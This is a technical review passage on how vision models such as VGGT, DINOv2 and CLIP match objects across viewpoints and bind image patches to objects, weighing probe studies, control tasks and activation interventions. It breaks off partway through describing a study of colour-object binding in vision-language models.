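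The researchers picked points on one image of A and looked at where VGGT's attention went in the other image. In a middle layer, attention from a point on a chair, for example, went to the same part of the chair in the second view. This suggests that VGGT matches objects part by part, though the evidence is a few examples with points chosen by hand.

Trials that are hard for VGGT also tend to be hard for people. The researchers divided the trials into 30 groups by how much higher VGGT's confidence was for the pair it classified as matching than for the other two pairs. Human accuracy was 63.0% in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest.

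Bonnen and colleagues then found the earliest layer from which the cosine choice stayed correct. People took longer on trials that VGGT solved in later layers, with a correlation of 0.80 between group averages. However, grouping trials averages out much of the noise, and the correlation was only 0.16 after controlling for the model's confidence. They acknowledge that the match in timing may reflect trial difficulty rather than a shared method.

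### Confidence when there is no common scene

*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) tested VGGT and similar models on images that were not different views of one scene. The tests mixed photographs from nine scenes, repeated the same photograph several times, and replaced photographs with random noise. The models still produced detailed 3D reconstructions. When the photographs came from randomly chosen scenes, VGGT found a shared region in 41.3% of the pairs from different scenes. It found one in every pair of noise images.

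VGGT's confidence was more informative than its reconstructions:

| Images | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph repeated | 2.39 | 1.17 |
| Different views of one scene | 2.12 | 1.09 |
| Photographs from randomly chosen scenes | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Paul and colleagues call confidence "only a weak failure signal". This is clearly true of DUSt3R, which gave noise a higher confidence score (2.91) than real scenes (2.61). But VGGT's confidence fell almost to its minimum when the photographs did not belong together. That supports Bonnen and colleagues' use of it, since their method only requires matching pairs to score higher than the other pairs in the same trial.

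The three-image method always rejects one image, even if all three show the same car or three different cars. A researcher would need a confidence threshold to decide whether a single pair shows one object. Confidence varied so much among genuine scenes that a threshold might reject some of them, especially if a large change of viewpoint makes depth harder to predict.

Telling unrelated scenes apart is also easier than telling apart two cars of the same model. *Doppelgangers++*, an earlier study cited by Paul and colleagues, found that MASt3R confuses surfaces that look alike but belong to different places. It is still unknown whether VGGT's confidence would fall for two nearly identical cars.

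The same study measured DINOv2's cosine similarity at points matched by other models. In the random mixtures, points that MASt3R matched had an average similarity of 0.66 if they came from the same scene and 0.23 if they did not. For points that VGGT matched, the averages were 0.35 and 0.18, and the two sets of scores overlapped considerably. Cosine similarity can therefore help show whether two images come from the same scene, but how much it helps depends on which points are compared. Paul and colleagues note that DINOv2's features describe what a region means and do not identify a physical point.

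### How matching fails as the camera moves

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, that single-image models match objects poorly across large changes of viewpoint. They compared the models' activations, without training a probe, to find patches in two images that showed the same physical point. They used indoor scenes and objects rotated by up to 120 degrees.

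Most models matched points accurately across small camera movements but poorly across large ones. Stable Diffusion (an image generator) and SAM (a model for outlining objects) went from among the best on small movements to the worst on large ones. DINOv2's accuracy fell less than that of most models, but it was still very low on large movements.

The mistakes were often between parts of the same type. On chairs seen from different sides, Stable Diffusion confused one leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another. It seemed to match a leg on the right of one picture to a leg on the right of the other, even if the chair had turned. Its activations therefore carried information about a part's type and position in the picture, but did not reliably distinguish one leg from another.

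El Banani and colleagues compared this with a popular test of semantic correspondence, in which a model matches, for example, one dog's left ear to another's. Across models, scores on that test correlated more strongly with scores for predicting depth and surface orientation from one image than with scores for matching points across views. Matching parts between two dogs is evidence that a model represents the categories they share, but the model may still be unable to identify the same dog in another image.

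DINOv2 did much better when the researchers trained a probe to estimate depth from its activations, and the probe recovered details as fine as a cow's ear. This fits VGGT's use of a frozen first stage. DINOv2's activations contain a lot of information about 3D shape that comparing them directly does not reveal, and VGGT later showed that a model can use such information across views, at least when it processes the views together.

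**Unstable viewpoints.** A small movement of the camera can also cause a large change in the activations. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured this for nine models, including DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. One of their collections had 8,200 household objects, each with 72 images at 5-degree steps around it. They defined the instability of a view v as its average cosine distance from the N views close to it:

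instability(v) = (1/N) Σ [1 − cos(f(v), f(u))]

Here f(v) is the model's vector for view v, and the sum runs over the nearby views u. A view counted as unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that model and collection.

Some unstable views are "accidental", meaning that the camera angle happens to hide the object's 3D structure. For example, a painting seen exactly from the side is a thin line. Accidental views of different objects formed a tight cluster in CLIP's activations, so a painting's edge-on view may be closer to another object's edge-on view than to its own front view. No model could be expected to recognise the painting from that view, because the identifying details are missing.

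Other unstable views show enough of the object, but from an unusual angle. In one case, a mattress seen from the front looked like a closed laptop to a model. CLIP's accuracy in naming the household objects shows how much the viewpoint matters:

| Type of view | Correct name among CLIP's top five |
|---|---|
| Stable | 68.7% |
| Unusual | 42.6% |
| Accidental | 3.0% |

The unusual views that were unstable differed widely between models. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.12, where 1 would mean identical lists, compared with 0.52 for accidental views. The overlap for stable views was 0.99, but a high value was almost guaranteed, because if 3% of views are unstable for each model, the lists of stable views must overlap by at least 0.94. Which unusual views are difficult therefore seems to depend mostly on the model, while accidental views are difficult for many models.

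### CLIP-blind pairs

The opposite error is to give similar vectors to images that differ in an obvious way. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP (less than about 18 degrees apart) and below 0.6 in DINOv2 (more than 53 degrees apart), and called them "CLIP-blind pairs".

These thresholds don't prove that CLIP misses the difference. Tacheny found that the same cosine can mean very different things in different text encoders, and a later step could still tell apart images whose embeddings are 18 degrees apart. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour. They selected 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about a visible difference in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

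They put the same questions to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words and often use CLIP to process the images. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would earn 25%. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. One would expect this from a model that can't tell the two images apart, because it would give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

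More training data and larger networks helped CLIP-style models with only two of the nine types of difference the researchers identified, colour and an object's state. The other seven, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, remained difficult. The researchers tested ten models on 15 pairs of each type, so a single pair changes a model's score on that type by 6.7 percentage points. All of these models were available by early 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

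*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) cites research suggesting that some visual failures arise in the language part of these systems, even when the image encoder has the necessary information. *Eyes Wide Shut?* provides some evidence that the language part is not the only cause. When the researchers mixed DINOv2's activations into one system and retrained it, the system answered more of the questions correctly, although it became worse at following instructions.

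DINOv2 succeeds on these pairs but scores low on the three-image task, and the two results are compatible because the tasks require different things. For CLIP-blind pairs, a model's embeddings need to differ when, for example, a dog has turned from left to right. To match the same dog from both sides, the embeddings need to stay similar despite that change. A measure that responds strongly to every visible difference will do well on the first task and badly on the second. For the same reason, a low cosine similarity in DINOv2 is not evidence that two images show different individuals.

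### Asking models whether two objects are the same

Another approach is to ask a model directly instead of examining its activations. Berman and Deng showed vision-language models an object made of two to six flat shapes, then a second image with some extra shapes. In half the trials, the second image contained the same object, moved or turned as a whole. In the other half, at least one part had also shifted relative to the rest, which made it a different object under the test's rules.

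Berman and Deng used 200 trials in which the parts of the object touched each other. No model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the one person who took the test answered every trial correctly. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a slight ability but not one close to the human level. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

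Two variations complicate the result. The parts did not touch in one, and in the other the object did not move, so a model could solve it by comparing pixels. OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 points on both but stayed more than 25 points below the human score.

Berman and Deng infer that these models process connected objects less carefully. The instructions may also have contributed. When the parts did not touch, the question stated that the object could move, rotate and change size as a whole. The standard question explained only that moving a part separately would create a different object, although two worked examples came before each question.

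The test is good evidence that these models could not reliably apply a simple rule for sameness, but it does not change the viewpoint in three dimensions. The rule is also stricter than the one people use for real objects, since a car is still the same car after someone opens a door.

*M4World* (2026) describes a system that generates driving videos from several camera angles. To check that a vehicle looks consistent across views, its developers cut it out of each view and ask a vision-language model whether the pictures show the same object. The score is the percentage of "yes" answers. Every group of pictures is supposed to show one object, so a model that always answered "yes" would give the system a perfect score. Including groups that show different vehicles would reveal whether the model does this.

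*OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests matching less directly, by showing a model two views of a scene and asking how many objects of a certain kind the scene contains, counting each one once. If each photograph shows two cars, the scene may contain two, three or four, depending on how many appear in both. A wrong total could mean that the model overlooked a car rather than matched the cars incorrectly, so it helps to ask for the number in each photograph as well.

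## Probes trained to tell whether two image patches belong to one object

Object binding concerns the parts of a single photograph, unlike matching an object across viewpoints, which involves separate photographs. To find out whether a vision transformer's activations show which patches belong together, researchers train a probe on photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The probe uses the activation vectors of two patches to predict whether they belong to the same object.

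Unlike cosine similarity, a probe can learn which coordinates matter, so it can find information that a fixed formula misses. But its success may depend on what it learned from the labelled pairs as well as on the model.

### Why a weighted sum is not enough

Suppose that one coordinate of a patch's vector is 1 on car A and −1 on car B. A probe could add the two patches' values or multiply them:

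| Patches | Values | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both on B | −1 and −1 | −2 | 1 |
| One on each car | 1 and −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum for different cars lies between the two sums for the same car, so no single threshold separates them. Giving the patches different weights u and v doesn't help. The same-car pairs then score u + v and −u − v, and the different-car pairs score u − v and v − u. Both kinds average 0, so no threshold can separate them. The product does separate them. This is the XOR problem again, with −1 in place of 0.

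Li and colleagues compared four kinds of probe. In the formulas, x and y are the two patches' vectors, and w, W and b are learned:

| Probe | Score | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·x + w·y + b | A weighted sum of the coordinates |
| Diagonal quadratic | w₁x₁y₁ + … + wₙxₙyₙ + b | Products of matching coordinates |
| Quadratic | xᵀWy + b, or Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ + b | Products of any two coordinates |
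| Pointwise | p·q, or Σ p(c)q(c) | The probability that each patch, taken alone, belongs to category or object c |

The dot product is the quadratic probe with W set to the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere) and b set to 0. A variation on the two-car model shows how learning W can help. The first two coordinates stand for "door" and "wheel", and the last two for car A and car B. A's door is (3, 0, 1, 0), A's wheel is (0, 3, 1, 0) and B's wheel is (0, 3, 0, 1). The dot product is 1 for A's door and wheel but 9 for the two wheels. If W has 1s in the last two places on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the scores become 1 and 0, so the pair from the same car scores higher.

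A diagonal probe is enough here because each car has its own coordinate. But a network might spread the information over two coordinates, so that x₁ + x₂ is 1 on A and −1 on B. The probe then needs the product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂), which includes x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and only the full quadratic probe has weights for those terms. Li and colleagues make the full probe's matrix W symmetric, but for vectors of 1,024 numbers it still has 524,800 distinct entries, compared with 1,024 weights in the diagonal probe. They also penalise large weights, which encourages W to depend on few directions.

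Self-attention compares patches using a score of the same form. Each attention head multiplies every patch's vector h by learned matrices to get a query, W_Q h, and a key, W_K h. The dot product of patch i's query with patch j's key is hᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)hⱼ, a quadratic score with its own learned matrix, W_QᵀW_K. This score determines how much information the head moves from patch j to patch i. Li and colleagues therefore expected that a transformer might represent which patches belong together in a form that a quadratic probe can decode.

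### Accuracy on labelled photographs

Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with labelled objects. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. It did better than the pointwise probe for categories, which gives two patches on different cars a high score whenever it classifies both as "car". It also did better than a pointwise probe that first assigned each patch to an individual object. This second comparison is harder to interpret because that pointwise probe was trained on a different task, sorting patches among ten candidate objects per image.

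They then used the quadratic probe to compare models. In most pairs, the two patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The last column shows how many of that rule's errors the probe eliminates.

| Model | Accuracy at the best layer | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
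| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

A simple baseline that applies a threshold to the distance between two patches' embeddings was correct 77.16% of the time, which is higher than MAE's best result.

Li and colleagues also found that the quadratic probe beat cosine similarity, but their comparison put the cosine at a disadvantage. They trained only the constant b in a score that combines b with the cosine. (The printed formula has a minus sign before the cosine, which may be a misprint.) Training b brings the average predicted probability close to the true share of same-object pairs, 27.4%. If the average cosine were 0.3, b would be about −1.3, and even two identical vectors would get a probability of only about 43%, so the classifier would label every pair "different". A fairer comparison would tune the threshold separately.

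### What a low score means

Li and colleagues conclude from MAE's low score that binding depends on how a model was trained. However, DINOv2 processed each photograph whole, while CLIP processed it in separate pieces of 224 by 224 pixels, which the researchers cut to keep the patches the same size. An object could extend over several pieces, so part of DINOv2's lead may come from having the whole scene.

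MAE also did very well on simpler images. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used pictures of two identical blobs a few pixels apart and trained quadratic probes to tell whether two patches belonged to the same blob. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 50.1% of the time. The best accuracy was 99.0% for MAE, 98.7% for DINOv2 and 91.3% for the better of two CLIP models. MAE's activations can therefore contain binding information, at least for simple shapes.

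In general, a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is missing. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding information as the amount by which a representation reduces uncertainty about which objects a scene contains. For example, suppose a scene is equally likely to contain either a red square and a blue circle, or a blue square and a red circle. Both scenes contain the same colours and shapes, so a list of those features leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues prove that a probe's average prediction loss is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains given the representation. If the loss in this example is 0.3 bits, the representation contains at least 0.7 bits of binding information, and a better probe might extract more.

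This result also limits one of their conclusions. They report that in scenes with several objects, the class token encodes less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together encode nearly all of it. But they showed only that their probes extracted less than half from the class token. Their study also concerns which features belong together, whereas Li and colleagues studied which patches do. A model could group the patches of each shape correctly and still attach the wrong colour to a shape when it summarises the scene.

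### Identical cars in one image

Li and colleagues applied the probe to different layers of DINOv2-Large, using an image of two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In early layers, patches with similar surfaces got high same-object scores. In the middle layers, the scores increasingly distinguished individual cars. In later layers, the scores followed category, and patches on different red cars scored as if they belonged to one object.

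The researchers examined this more closely in an image with two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12, pairs with one patch on each car correctly scored near 0. The scores then rose, and by the final layer many were near 1.

Only position can distinguish matching patches on the two cars. Li and colleagues prove that if two identical patches also had identical position vectors, self-attention would give them identical outputs. Both patches would have the same query, so they would attend to the same patches with the same weights. This fits their finding that a probe for a patch's coordinates became much less accurate at layer 21. They suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and discards precise positions once they are no longer useful.

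They also placed four identical cars in an image and subtracted the vector for each patch of car A from the vectors for the matching patches of cars B, C and D. The differences formed three clusters, one each for B, C and D. They interpret these clusters as representations of individual objects. But each car was also in a different location, so the clusters might represent only location. One could check this by repeating the subtraction with patches of road beside the cars. If those differences fell into the same clusters, the clusters would not be specific to the cars.

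The shift towards categories in later layers may partly reflect the probe's training. Exact duplicates are rare in ordinary photographs, so a probe trained on such images can do well by relying on category and may never learn to use the information that distinguishes duplicates. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports that some late attention heads do distinguish identical objects. In layer 10 of 12-layer versions of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, patches on pixel-identical copies of a zebra attended to different regions. When the researchers moved one copy, its region moved with it, while the other copy's region barely changed.

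### How accuracy depends on distance and category

A probe with an average accuracy of 90% could be much less accurate on some kinds of patch pairs than on others. Singal's preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) examined these differences by training same-object probes on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large. Half of the training pairs were patches from the same object, and half were patches from different objects.

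For pairs from the same object, the predicted probability that they belonged together fell as the patches got further apart. These are the averages for DINOv3 on ADE20K, with distances measured in patches:

| Size of the object | 0–3 apart | 6–10 apart | 15–22 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 patches | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 64 patches or more | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The rows are similar, so distance matters much more than size. Singal describes the decline with the formula

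P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the floor at which it levels off. On COCO, another collection of labelled photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore halved roughly every four patches. CLIP showed a similar decline, while the probe barely beat guessing on MAE.

Singal takes the nonzero floor as evidence that distant patches of an object remain linked. But the decay curves include only same-object pairs, and a floor of 0.43 would be weak evidence of a link if patches from different objects got the same probability at that distance. The floor also depends on the layer. In DINOv2, it falls from 0.53 at the earliest layer tested to almost zero at the last.

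Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Large objects are difficult because two of their patches can be far apart, such as those at the two ends of a bus, while the patches of a tiny object are all neighbours.

Sharing a category caused a different kind of error. When two patches came from different objects, the probe recognised this less often if the objects belonged to the same category:

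| Model | Loss of accuracy with the quadratic probe | Loss with a cosine classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 13.5 points | 4.8 points |
| DINOv3 | 12.5 points | 6.0 points |

The loss was still 12.6 points after Singal matched the pairs for distance, and 13.1 points after matching for object size. Partly hidden objects at first seemed easier to bind by 8 to 10 points, but this advantage disappeared among objects of similar size.

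Singal argues that the trained probe depends on category more than the general similarity of the vectors would explain. The cosine classifier's performance drops less when objects share a category, but that doesn't mean it is better at telling individuals apart, since a classifier that guessed at random would show no drop.

### Object identity or local coherence

Li and colleagues interpret a successful probe as evidence that the model represents which object each patch belongs to. Singal proposes that the probe detects local coherence, meaning that nearby patches tend to go together, plus a weaker signal for category. The two interpretations predict similar accuracy in most photographs, because an object's patches are usually close together and neighbouring objects usually belong to other categories.

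Singal's results are evidence against a reliable label for each object. If every patch of a bus carried the same distinctive label, a probe could link the front to the back as easily as two adjacent windows. Tartaglini and Lepori's scrambled images also show the importance of simple cues. They broke up the outlines of their blobs by rotating the patches or shuffling them within the area the blobs covered. The best accuracy for MAE fell from 99.0% to 87.3%, which suggests that continuous outlines help, though the unfamiliar look of the images may also have hurt the probe. Accuracy was still far above chance, so much of the probe's success did not require intact outlines.

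However, the probe's training might produce the same pattern. In Singal's training data, same-object pairs would usually be closer together than different-object pairs, and different objects would often belong to different categories. A probe can reduce its errors by relying on distance and category even if the activations also contain better information about individual objects. Singal controlled for these cues when testing the probes, but not when training them.

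Singal argues that the decline with distance comes from the representation, since two other kinds of probe also showed the decline. One weighted the products of matching coordinates, like Li and colleagues' diagonal probe, and the other was a small neural network. But all three probes learned from pairs sampled in the same way, so they could share a bias. In DINOv3, the drop in probability from near to far pairs also varied by probe, from 0.19 to 0.44.

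*Objects as Addresses* avoids this problem by not training a probe. The researchers compared two patches on one zebra, for example, with two patches on different zebras in the same photograph. They included equal numbers of both kinds of pair at every distance and direction. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. On COCO, proximity alone gave an AUC of 0.79 before this matching and chance level afterwards.

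They then scored the pairs by the cosine similarity of the patch vectors and by how much attention the two patches paid to each other. The results for Pascal VOC, a third collection of photographs, were:

| Model | Cosine similarity | Attention in a selected head |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| MAE | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 0.60 | 0.65 |

When category and distance no longer help, the cosine between two patch vectors predicts whether they belong to one object only slightly better than guessing. Attention does much better in three of these models, so the networks compute something about individual objects that local coherence and category cannot explain. MAE is again among the best, despite its low score on ADE20K.

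Another test used different body parts of people in the same photograph. A head and a torso look different, but in one DINOv2 attention head, patches on the same person tended to attend to the same region. The average location of that attention was a much better sign of binding than the cosine similarity of the patch vectors, distinguishing individuals with an AUC of 0.935 compared with 0.651.

One limit of this evidence is that the researchers used object labels from 102 photographs to choose the best layers and heads, although they tested them on other photographs. Another is that with an AUC of 0.8, a different-object pair outranks a same-object pair one time in five. Also, nobody trained a quadratic probe on the patch vectors for these matched pairs, so we don't know whether one could do as well. Training one would be a good way to choose between the two interpretations, because if it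 did well, the vectors would contain more information about individual objects than local coherence and category provide.

### Why the accuracies are not comparable

The studies give their probes different pairs to classify:

| Study | Share of same-object pairs | Different-object pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 27.4% | Randomly sampled patches |
| Singal | 50% in training | Patches from any two objects |
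| Tartaglini and Lepori | About 50% | Patches from two identical shapes |
| *Objects as Addresses* | 50% | Same category, with matched distance and direction |

The mix of same-object and different-object pairs can change a probe's accuracy even when the probe stays the same. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of same-object pairs and 94% of different-object pairs. With Li and colleagues' mix, its accuracy would be 90.2%, the same as they found for DINOv2-Large. With equal numbers of each kind, it would be 87%. The difficulty of the pairs also affects accuracy, since patches from a car door and the sky are much easier to tell apart than patches from two identical cars. We therefore can't conclude from 90.2% on ADE20K and 98.7% on blobs that DINOv2 binds blobs better than real objects.

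### Information that a model may not use

A probe can extract information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues looked for signs that the model uses this information by comparing the probe's score for each pair of patches with the attention from one patch to the other in the next layer. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers, so the score accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in attention in these layers. This is consistent with modest use, since attention also serves other purposes, but removing or inserting the signal is a more direct test.

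Another problem is that a powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself. An image's raw pixels contain all the information needed to find the objects in it, but they do not represent which parts belong together in any useful sense. A large enough probe trained on the pixels could still learn to find the objects, and its accuracy would then come from its own computation.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this in language models. A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that the probe can only memorise. For example, if the real task is to label each word's part of speech, the control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

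| Probe and task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, parts of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Bilinear, grammatical links between words | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |

The small neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. The last row is the most relevant to object binding, because a bilinear probe also scores pairs of vectors through a learned matrix. It memorised the arbitrary links almost as well as it learned the real ones. Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal report control tasks, so it is unclear how much their probes could memorise.

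Low selectivity can come from the model's activations rather than a fault in the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to probe a language model. This method scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would have made it the least selective probe, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that results on random labels reflect only the probe. If a model's activations make it easy to identify each word, they also make it easy to look up a random label for that word.

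A good control task therefore targets the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a recent example from language models. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would help a model when the researchers inserted them elsewhere. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position in the chain. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better than this second control.

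The obvious shortcuts for a probe comparing two image patches are the distance and direction between them. A control task could give each combination of distance and direction a random label, such as "same" for all pairs three patches apart horizontally. If a quadratic probe learned these labels easily, it could also have learned how likely patches at each distance are to belong to one object, without using anything specific to the objects in the image.

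### Testing a probe outside its training range

Probes may also succeed only because the test images resemble the training images. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) studied this with probes for the direction from which a camera views two objects. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and adjusted the camera to keep the spheres' centres at the same two pixels. The probes could not use the spheres' positions in the image, but shadows, perspective and apparent sizes still changed with the viewing direction.

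Ding trained linear probes on eight frozen models, including DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and several image generators. For comparison, Ding gave a small neural network only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. The training cameras followed circular paths, and the test cameras followed ellipses that were partly outside the area the circles covered. A test position counted as within the training range if the nearest training camera was less than a quarter of the spheres' separation away, and as outside if it was at least half the separation away. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

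| Source of the prediction | Error within the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the eight models | 2.1° to 4.5° | 6.2° to 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Measured shapes and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Within the range, the measurements worked as well as the models' activations, so an ordinary test would not show whether a probe relied on more than a few visible cues. Outside the range, the measurements failed but most of the probes remained accurate. Those probes must have relied on something more general than the relation between shadows and directions that the other network had learned.

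This conclusion does not extend to all objects. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, the probes for DINOv2 and one of the image generators failed outside the range. The visible top of a cylinder changes with the camera's height as well as its direction, and the distant test cameras were at heights that the training cameras had not used near those directions. With scanned household objects, probes trained on a single pair of objects were accurate only within the range. The range also describes only the probes' training data, and the vision models may have learned from viewpoints similar to those outside it. Even a successful result would not show whether the models use the viewing direction.

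Researchers could test a same-object probe in a similar way, by training it only on patches up to six apart and testing it on patches fifteen apart, using same-object and different-object pairs with matching distances. Singal's decay curves do not show whether a probe can generalize this way, because the training pairs were not limited to short distances. Researchers could also hold out photographs with several objects of one category for testing. If a probe trained on nearby patches could also tell which distant patches belonged together, it would have learned something more general than local coherence. If it failed, the activations might still contain the information in a form that changes with distance, so researchers would need to train a probe directly on distant pairs to find out.

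## Interventions that test what a model treats as the same

A probe can find a same-object signal that the model never uses, and two vectors can be similar in ways that don't affect the output. To find out what a model uses, researchers change part of its activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

In the two-car model, the last two coordinates are (1, 0) for car A and (0, 1) for car B. A researcher could take the activations for a photograph of A, replace (1, 0) with (0, 1), leave the view coordinates unchanged and run the remaining layers. If the model gives its answer for B, the later layers use those coordinates to tell the cars apart. If the answer stays the same, the later layers may ignore the coordinates, or the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

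A changed answer can also mislead. Setting both coordinates to 0 creates a vector that no photograph of either car would produce, so the output might change only because the later layers never received such a vector in training. A good experiment therefore tests a prediction about which new answer the edit should produce, or compares the edit with an equally large change that should not affect the answer.

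Researchers can also change an image as much as possible while keeping the model's activations almost the same.

### Shuffling the binding signal in DINOv2

Li and colleagues intervened at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where their quadratic probe was most accurate. The probe compares two patches through a learned matrix W. They multiplied each patch's vector by W and treated the result as the patch's binding component, meaning the part that marks which object it belongs to. They then altered this component in two ways:

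- Shuffling gives patches the binding components of other patches, chosen at random from the same image.
- Insertion uses outlines that people drew around the objects. It replaces a patch's component with (1 − α) × (the average component for its object) + α × (its own component). When α is 0, all the patches of a car get the same component.

The later layers then processed the altered vectors, and linear classifiers used the final layer's output to divide photographs from ADE20K into regions. Semantic segmentation only requires labeling each region with a category, so two adjacent cars can form a single region, while instance segmentation requires separating them.

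The score for both tasks is the mean intersection over union. For each region, this is the area that the prediction and the correct answer share, divided by the total area that either covers. If a car covers 100 patches, and the classifier marks 100 patches of which 80 are correct, the score is 80/120, or 67%.

| Change at layer 18 | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | Pretraining loss |
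|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half of the components shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All components shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Insertion, α = 0.5 | 44.91% | 36.37% | – |
| Insertion, α = 0 | 43.59% | 37.02% | – |

Shuffling reduced the instance score by about a fifth and the semantic score by about a ninth. One would expect this pattern if the component helps separate individual objects. Full insertion also improved only the instance score.

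The pretraining loss measures how well DINOv2's outputs for different crops of a photograph agree. Li and colleagues used the trained model as both student and teacher, and left out the loss term for hidden patches, where binding might help most. They did not measure the loss after insertion because the crops divide the image into different patches.

### What the shuffling may have disrupted

Li and colleagues caution that they assumed a clean split between features and binding, and they do not claim a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

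The assumed split matters because the weights W were learned to make a probe accurate and may select more than binding information. In the version of the two-car model with coordinates for "door", "wheel", car A and car B, an ideal W would keep the two car coordinates and set the others to 0. If W also kept half of the "door" coordinate, shuffling would move information about doors between patches too. Singal's finding that same-object probes depend partly on category makes this plausible. The fall in the semantic score also fits this explanation, since labeling both objects as cars wouldn't require a signal that only distinguished one car from the other. But binding could still help with categories, for example by letting a clear view of a wheel influence the label of a blurry door.

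Li and colleagues trained new segmentation classifiers on the altered activations, so a lower score shows that the final layer contained less usable information, but not that the original model had relied on the missing information. Insertion also supplies the correct object outlines, so a new classifier could benefit from any marker shared by all of an object's patches, even one the original model had never used.

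The change in pretraining loss avoids both problems because it is computed from the model's own outputs, without outlines or new classifiers. However, almost any large disturbance in the middle of a network might raise the loss.

A useful control would be to choose random directions in activation space, scale the resulting component to the same average size as the binding component, and shuffle it in the same way. If this lowered the instance score by much less than 7 points, the damage would depend on what the binding component contains and not just on the size of the change. Li and colleagues do not report this control in their results or in their appendix on the ablations.

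Insertion is a partial substitute, since it also changes the components and did not harm instance segmentation. But averaging disrupts the components less than shuffling does, and the correct outlines could have made up for any damage.

To separate binding from category, one could exchange components only between objects of the same kind, such as two cars in one photograph. Each patch would still have a component from a car, but for some patches it would be the wrong car. If the component marks individual objects, the instance score should fall and the semantic score should hardly change.

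The probe's scores correlate modestly with attention (0.163 and 0.201), which is weaker evidence that the model uses the binding signal. Li and colleagues calculated these correlations from their image of two identical cars and a boat. Both were statistically significant, but an image with 1,369 patches has almost 1.9 million ordered pairs, so even a tiny correlation could be significant.

Distance between patches could produce a correlation between attention and same-object scores, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object and may attend to each other for other reasons. In deeper layers, some pairs had high attention despite low same-object scores, perhaps because the network reuses background patches for internal calculations. Measuring attention before and after shuffling the binding components would be a more direct test than the correlation.

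### Editing which animal a model describes

Editing DINOv2 can raise or lower a score, but the model doesn't answer in words. Vision-language models do, so researchers can predict exactly which wrong answer an edit should cause. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) made such predictions for edits to the signals that link colours to objects.

Their hypothesis is that these models give each object a "position ID", a vector that marks where the object is but not what it looks like. Suppose that an image shows a red dolphin on the left and a green camel on the right, and the model has to continue the sentence "There is a red dolphin and a". It would do this in three steps:

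1. Find the position ID of the red dolphin.
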